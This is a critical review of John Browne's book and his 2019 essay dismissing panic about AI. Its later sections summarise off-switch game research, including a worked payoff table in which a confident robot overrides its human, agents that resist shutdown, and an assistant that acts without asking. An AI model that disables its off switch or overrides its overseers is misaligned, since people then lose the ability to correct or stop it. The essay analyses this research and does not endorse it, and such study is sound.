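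Prominent people endorsed the book, including Tony Blair, the economist Diane Coyle and the Indian industrialist Ratan Tata. Several endorsers had connections with Browne or the book. Norman Foster appears in it, and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, shared the first Queen Elizabeth Prize in 2013, when Browne chaired its foundation. Publishers usually collect endorsements from an author's acquaintances, so these connections are not improper, but the endorsements are weak evidence of the book's quality.

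### Engineering bodies

The Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy, held an evening event for the book at its London headquarters in September 2019. Its president, Steve Holliday, interviewed Browne in front of a full room and called the book a "tour de force", according to the institute's *‘Engineering makes everything possible’*. Browne was an honorary fellow of the institute and still worked in the industry, as executive chairman of L1 Energy and co-chairman of the oil and gas producer Wintershall Dea. Holliday was also a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, where Browne had been president. Hosts rarely criticise a guest's book at such an event, and these professional ties gave Holliday further reason to praise it.

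The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering supported the book by publishing an excerpt on 1 July 2019. Its staff introduced the excerpt with sentences taken almost unchanged from the publisher's description, including the claim that people "need not and must not put the brakes on technological advance". They disclosed that Browne chaired the prize's foundation. They chose the passage about Langer, so the excerpt promoted both the chairman's book and one of the prize's winners.

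The magazine of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body based in Britain, ran an interview with Browne, *Book Interview*, instead of a review. No independent review in an engineering journal has come to light; the closest is the one in American Scientist, a general science magazine. The lack of an engineering review is a pity, because engineers could have checked technical claims that Winchester, Clegg and Kim were in no position to test, such as how soon Langer's device might help patients or whether batteries could power an aircraft at cruising altitude.

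## Browne's talks and interviews, and his case against panic about AI

Some interviewers asked Browne whether people ought to hold some technologies back, a question most reviewers had not addressed. In The Guardian's *Ex-BP boss John Browne* (2019), published nine days after the book, he said that some advances are "not good for humans until they are confined in the right way", and named bomb material, pathogens and poison gas. This is hard to reconcile with the book's line about not putting the brakes on.

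In the same interview he objected to Stanford University software designed to tell gay people from straight people by their faces, and to China's use of facial recognition to control ethnic minorities. He was still chairing Huawei's British board. A year later, in *Engineering the future*, an interview for the wealth magazine Spear's (Marsh, 2020), he said he had taken the job in 2015, before it was so sensitive, and warned that excluding Huawei from Britain's 5G networks would set the country back a long way and "cost everyone a fortune". A week after the interview appeared, the government ordered operators to remove the company's 5G equipment by 2027, and accepted that this would delay the networks by two to three years. Ministers judged greater security worth a slower rollout, a trade-off that Browne's general argument leaves little room for.

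### What the other appearances added

Much of the promotion repeated the book. Hay Festival's *John Browne talks to Spencer Kelly* (2019) uses almost the publisher's words to advertise a conversation with a BBC technology presenter, and the IET's magazine introduced its interview by reassuring readers that the news is not all bad. At the Royal Institution, Browne talked with the broadcaster Vivienne Parry for nearly an hour and a half about subjects from robots to climate change. He was more specific with people from business and industry.

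In Goldman Sachs' *Lord John Browne, Author of Make, Think, Imagine*, he says that oil companies must be accountable for the carbon in what they produce, and that they have the technology to capture it before or after the fuel is burned. He told Marsh that this technology is still too expensive. These remarks mean that the main obstacle is cost, which leads back to government incentives. The Society of Petroleum Engineers reports that he wants methane emissions cut to zero with better remote sensing. It also mentions a need for "public policy engineering", a very broad use of the word "engineering", so that the public supports such measures and somebody enforces them.

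He also told SPE that engineers save more lives than clinicians, through clean water and clean air. The claim is plausible for water, but clean air is a more awkward example because much of that work removes pollution from other engineered products.

Browne drew a new argument from Covid-19. He told Marsh that Germany had contained the virus better than Britain partly because it still had companies all over the country making medical equipment and running laboratory tests, and he agreed that the loss of British industry had added to the death toll. The comparison suggests that industry mattered but can't show how much, because Germany also began with far more intensive-care beds and a network of local health offices to trace contacts. In any case, it is an argument for keeping factories that can make existing products quickly, not for faster innovation.

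Browne ends the book's last chapter worrying that engineering is splitting into specialisms, yet he advised young engineers at a BAE Systems factory to master one discipline before broadening out (Aldred, 2019, *Former BP boss discusses future of engineering*). In Forbes India's *The Solution To Big Tech Problems Is More Engineering, Not Less* (2019), he partly rejected the slogan that data is the new oil. He replied that nobody can do anything with data without energy, and that the cloud is really a lot of huge data centres full of powerful computers. The point was useful in 2019, and AI's electricity demands have since made it more so.

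### Why Browne doubted that AGI would come

Browne's fullest statement on AI is *Don't Panic about AI*, an essay published in Scientific American on 10 December 2019. He starts with narrow AI, systems that engineers build for one kind of task and that are good only at that task. Such systems already traded shares and translated languages, sometimes better than people. Some researchers wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, though definitions vary. Browne takes the possible benefits seriously and recalls a 1965 prediction by the mathematician Irving Good. Good thought that a machine cleverer than any person could improve itself, then use its greater ability to improve itself again, until it was far more intelligent than people. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile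 enough to tell them how to control it.

Browne agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the gravest risk from AGI is that it would pursue its objective at the expense of everything else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave Browne the example of someone who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, gets exactly that and regrets it. Browne doesn't expect machines to turn on people out of aggression or revenge, as they do in films.

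Browne then argues that AGI will not come soon, if ever. Russell told him it was several breakthroughs away. Tong Zhang, who had led AI research at the Chinese company Tencent, saw many obstacles, and the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal saw no practical reason for anyone to build it in the near future. Mark James, of the AI company Beyond Limits, thought researchers would have to rethink the problem from the beginning. Browne agrees with James and adds that nobody can engineer what they cannot define, and nobody has defined intelligence, which comes in musical, emotional, mathematical and other kinds. Zoubin Ghahramani, then chief scientist at Uber, told him that general intelligence does not exist.

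From this Browne concludes that many worries about AI "evaporate". He argues that engineers should make machines controllable and responsive to human needs, but need not write a rigid moral code into them. They should also aim for systems that think in ways people cannot, for instance by weighing thousands of variables at once.

The essay develops themes from two chapters of the book. "Think" covers Browne's view of computers as tools that extend human thought, and "Imagine" covers advanced AI and attempts to map the brain. In the essay he doubts that copying the brain is the best route to a powerful machine. This doubt is consistent with admiring the brain-mapping projects, since a map could help doctors even if it did not advance computing.

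Browne's conclusion is much stronger than the testimony he collected. Russell, Zhang and Breazeal were talking about how soon AGI might come, and a danger that is decades away can still need decades of preparation. Russell thought so, which is partly why he wrote *Human Compatible*. Only Ghahramani's remark suggests that AGI is impossible, and he also told Browne that the human brain is not the pinnacle of intelligence. If so, a machine might surpass people without resembling them. The danger Bostrom describes doesn't require a human-like mind either, only a machine that is very good at achieving its goals.

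The argument about definitions is weaker still. Engineers ran working steam engines for about a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them, and Browne usually likes such examples. The developers of modern AI didn't first define intelligence. They chose something measurable, such as how well a network predicts the next word of a text, and adjusted the network until the score improved, which also gave it many other abilities.

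Browne's argument against a rigid moral code is stronger, since the story of the golden touch is about a fixed instruction that left something out. But a machine that responded perfectly to a poisoner's needs would help with the poisoning. Someone has to decide which requests it should refuse, and that is a moral decision even if nobody writes it down as a code.

### A machine that accepts its off switch

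The safeguard Browne likes best comes from Russell, who proposed that engineers leave a machine uncertain about its objective. The machine would then look to people for evidence of what they want, and would let them switch it off. Russell had worked out the idea with three colleagues. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, bypassing its human supervisor, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait for the human to approve the action or switch the robot off.

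Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a well-informed human to decide, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. The robot does best by leaving its off switch working and letting the human decide, because it learns from the decision whether the action is good.

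The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the human makes mistakes. The table keeps the same payoffs and varies the robot's confidence that the action is good. The last column gives the rate of human error, in either direction, above which waiting is no longer the best choice.

| Confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a human who never errs | Highest tolerable error rate |
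|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | +6 | 43% |
| 90% | +7 | 0 | +9 | 18% |
| 99% | +9.7 | 0 | +9.9 | 2% |

If the robot were 99 per cent confident, it would override a human who was wrong one time in twenty. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that was mistakenly confident would also override a competent adult.

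Engineers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot with no idea what people want is safe but useless, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assumed that the robot is trying to benefit the human, and that it can learn about her wishes only from what she does with the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, use that source to learn what she wants and then decide for itself.

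Later work has tested these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports Russell's main point that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is imperfectly rational. But the proof makes uncertainty necessary, not sufficient, for leaving the switch alone. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth adds that a machine might not value learning, or might value it and still fail to learn what people prefer.

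The assumption that the human is well informed may matter most. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, studies cases in which the machine knows things the human does not. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which of two versions of an operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. The wrong code does little harm on the newer system but crashes the older one. If the assistant always asks first, the expected payoff is 1. If it runs the less dangerous code without asking and asks only about the other, the payoff rises to 1.75. So a perfectly helpful assistant working for a perfectly rational person would still sometimes act without asking her. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less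 often.

Philosophers disagree about how general the difficulty is. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives more reason for hope. A request to shut down is good evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human preferences would have a reason to comply. This helps only if engineers can build an agent that cares about those preferences.

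Browne's claim that Russell's approach offers "some protection" is fair. But he overstated its maturity when he counted it among "concrete solutions and safeguards", because in 2019 it was a promising theorem about a very simple game.

### The essay in the light of 2026

Browne's forecast has held up poorly. In 2019 he could say that machines beat people only at the tasks engineers had designed them for, although OpenAI's GPT-2, released ten months before the essay, already showed faint signs of broader ability. By late 2026 general-purpose models were writing software, holding conversations and doing research mathematics. James's belief that researchers would have to start again has also proved wrong, since most of this progress came from enlarging and refining the neural networks that Browne describes in "Think".

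Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition, but a single model that can write software, hold a conversation and work on research mathematics is not narrow AI in Browne's sense. The possibility that AGI will never arrive, which Browne left open with "if ever", now looks much less likely, even to someone who thinks today's models fall short.

His account of the danger has held up better because it did not depend on the forecast. A machine that pursues its objective at the expense of everything else is more worrying if it can do many kinds of work. The forecast's failure therefore removes Browne's main reason for calm and makes Bostrom's warning more pressing.

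It is not yet clear whether engineers can keep more capable systems controllable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* shows that researchers were still debating in 2026 what would make an agent accept shutdown. An off switch is also of little use to a supervisor who doesn't know what the machine is doing, and Garber and colleagues note that powerful systems may observe more than people can, because they compute faster and have more sensors. In 2019 Browne reassured people mainly by arguing that the machines could not do very much. This argument weakens as the machines improve, and he offered little else apart from Russell's theorem.

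### Automation and jobs

In the book, Browne responds to fears of mass unemployment by arguing that automation has so far created more jobs than it has destroyed. He also thinks some jobs are worth losing, and told SPE that it is best to have no people around a hazardous production plant.

Browne discussed the subject on BBC Radio 4 with Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and Antony Jenkins, a former head of Barclays. Jenkins, as quoted in 10x Banking's *Engineering our way to better lives*, thought the question was less whether to be optimistic than how to make Britain a leader, through skills, regulation and digital networks. On another occasion, Bell gave evidence to a House of Commons committee, where an MP reminded her that the Office for National Statistics thought automation could replace 1.5 million jobs and that the TUC thought it could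 lead to a four-day week. She answered that whether to be excited or worried depends on "the policy choices we make". Browne's history leaves out these choices, though much of what happens to people who lose their jobs depends on them. Those people can fail to recover even when the country gains jobs overall.

Browne may well be right about the past. But earlier machines mostly took over particular tasks and left people to move to others, and a machine that can learn most office tasks could take over those too. Whether it will is still unknown, and the record since the 1960s isn't enough to tell.

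### What Browne has said about AI since

Browne has said little about AI in public since the essay, and no statement in which he reconsiders AGI has come to light. His Fortune article *The U.K. mustn't forget its engineering strengths* (Browne, 2023) mentions AI once, as an "admittedly impressive" innovation that distracts society from the importance of engineering. The contrast is odd because his own definition of engineering includes software, which makes AI one of the largest engineering projects ever.

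By December 2025 he was talking about AI mainly as an investor. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Oil And Gas Sector* (2025), an interview on the podcast Cleaning Up, he said that AI was propping up the American stock market. Asked whether it was a bubble, he replied, "We'll know when it bursts." He said more about Technosylva, a company in which his climate fund had invested. Its software combines maps of power lines with data on trees, ground conditions and weather, predicts where a line might start a wildfire, and tells the electricity company which parts of the network to shut down. He was also excited about using AI to find enzymes that turn wood or waste into clean fuel, which scientists once had to search for one at a time. Both are good examples of the tools he had asked for in 2019, which handle more variables than a person can and leave people in charge. The interview did not cover AGI or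 the risks of AI.

Browne has a financial interest in AI. He chairs Avathon, an AI company, according to the World Resources Institute's biography, *Lord Browne of Madingley*. Climate One's biography, *Lord John Browne*, written when the book was new, already linked him to two firms that applied AI to shipping and energy. The note about him under the essay doesn't mention those firms. These ties don't make his arguments wrong, but readers of an essay against panic about AI would have wanted to know about them. He also co-chairs the council that advises the British prime minister on science and technology, so his opinion of AI may carry more weight now than it did in 2019. His most recent article in The Spectator's *John Browne*, written after the war in Iran drove up gas prices, is about energy security.
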